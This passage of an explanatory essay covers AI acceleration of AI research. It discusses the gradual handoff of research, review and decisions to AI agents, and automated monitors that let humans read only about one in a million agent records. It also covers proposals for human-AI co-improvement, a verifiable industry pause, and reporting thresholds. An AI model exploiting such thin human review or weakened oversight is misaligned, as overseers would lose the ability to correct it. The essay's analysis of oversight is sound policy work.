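This risk exists in both pictures, but it spreads differently. In a single line of successors, a fault may stay within one company, where every later model inherits it. If many developers rely on the same dataset or open model, a fault in it can reach all of them, but comparing their models with those of developers who did not use it could help reveal the problem.

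### Losing influence a little at a time

People could also lose control without any dramatic failure. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to describe companies giving AI agents research work, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions about what to study and what to release. Agents already do most of the research work. Companies are under pressure to continue because, by Amdahl's law, each remaining human step becomes a larger share of the delay as agents speed up the rest. According to Anthropic figures they quote, Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond.

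AI already does most of the work of reviewing what Anthropic's AI agents do. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read roughly one in a million of all records. Most activity is harmless and a good filter would pass on the worst cases, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. But human reviewers can only catch dangerous activity that the AI filter passes on to them.

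Pistillo and colleagues have good evidence that review is weakening, and that people may come to approve decisions they no longer understand. They also treat the 26 per cent of research work that Claude "leads" as a sign that companies are handing over high-level decisions, including those about safety and deployment. The figure doesn't show this, because a person still supervises that work, and they themselves find that people continue to set the broad direction and make the consequential choices. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who do less of the work may lose the expertise they need to notice mistakes. Both problems could arise without an intelligence explosion or a badly behaved AI.

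### Keeping people in the loop on purpose

Drexler would let people leave the research loop and supervise it from outside. Weston and Foerster, researchers at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, want people to stay in the loop. Their paper *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that developers train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to designing experiments and interpreting results. Developers would create benchmarks for collaboration and train models to do well on them, much as they have done for coding.

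Weston and Foerster expect this "co-improvement" to be both safer and faster than AI that improves itself alone. It would be safer because people could correct the direction of research at every step, including when the original goal turned out to be badly specified. It would be faster because people and AI are good at different things, and AI can't yet do all of the research. They acknowledge that AI already helps researchers, but they think its skill at collaboration is a by-product of general training and that developers could improve this skill a great deal by working on it directly.

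Weston and Foerster's position paper reports no experiment. Its claim about safety is plausible, because people who take part in the work are more likely to understand it than people who see 50 records a week. Its claim about speed holds only as long as people's contributions speed up the work more than their involvement slows it down. In advanced chess, human partners eventually became a source of errors. If the same happened in AI research, a company that kept people involved would progress more slowly, and its competitors might not keep them involved. Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so their proposal mainly affects how people reach that point and how much they understand when they do.

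### A pause that others can verify

If the main danger is one laboratory's AI pulling far ahead of everyone else's, the obvious policy is to watch the few leading laboratories and stop them at some threshold. In its June essay, Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that safety research and society can catch up. The company doesn't propose to stop alone. One laboratory could stop immediately, but this would mostly change which company leads, and the new leader might be the least cautious one.

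Anthropic expects that it would pause only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably paused too. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to accept the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification is the hardest part, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many ordinary uses, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems for weapons, but Anthropic notes that these took decades.

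In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Goldstein agrees with the warning but thinks Anthropic understated the obstacles to a pause. He points out that a global pause is impossible without China, which Anthropic's essay never mentions, and he thinks enforcing one would require physically monitoring the chip supply chain. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) draws attention to the essay's timing, because Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier. A commercial motive would be a reason to examine the company's claims closely, but hidden training runs would be just as hard to detect.

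### Policies for a whole field

Pausing the leading developers may achieve less if the gains come from many developers than if they come from one self-improving system, because the others can continue with published methods and open models.

| Policy | If one laboratory keeps its gains | If gains spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at the leading laboratories | Stops the main source of progress | Slows progress, but others can continue |
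| Limits on computing power | Slow the leader | Slow everyone who needs large experiments |
| Less publication of methods | Protects the leader's advantage | Weakens the feedback between laboratories |
| Safety standards for shared tools | Affect only what the leader takes from outside | Reduce faults that many developers would inherit |

Limits on computing power are the most robust of these, since they have some effect in both cases, although more efficient algorithms would gradually weaken them. Restricting publication is the most awkward, because it could slow a joint acceleration but would also strengthen whichever company was ahead and make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Weston and Foerster favour openness, with restrictions where needed to prevent harm. Drexler sees a similar choice in how a government arranges the industry. Concentrating AI in a few places makes it easier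 to control, while dividing complementary abilities among organisations makes them depend on one another and lets each see what the others are doing.

Whichever picture is right, governments need better information. Chan and colleagues recommend standard reports to governments and independent auditors on how fast algorithms are improving, what share of research contributions comes from AI, how companies supervise their internal agents, and any incidents. Pistillo and colleagues want a common standard for reporting how much review and decision-making companies have handed to AI, because each company now chooses its own measures.

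### What a laboratory's threshold could miss

A threshold that applies to one laboratory, such as Anthropic's twofold acceleration, could miss an acceleration across the field. Burtsev's result shows that laboratories can speed up together even if each would slow down on its own.

Whether a laboratory crosses a threshold depends on what the threshold counts. Suppose a laboratory used to make one unit of progress a year. Its own AI now adds 0.6 units, and methods that AI discovered at other laboratories add another 0.5. The laboratory is progressing 2.1 times as fast as before, but its own AI alone would have made it only 1.6 times as fast. It would cross a twofold threshold on total progress, but not one that counted only its own AI's contribution. If ten laboratories were in this position and all used the narrower test, the whole field could double its pace without any laboratory reporting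 that it had crossed its threshold.

Even a threshold on total progress measures speed rather than feedback, so it can't distinguish a one-off gain from the start of a longer acceleration. To tell these apart, a regulator would have to track the pace of progress over time and find out where each laboratory's new methods came from. No company can provide all of that information about its rivals, so someone with access to several laboratories would have to compile it.
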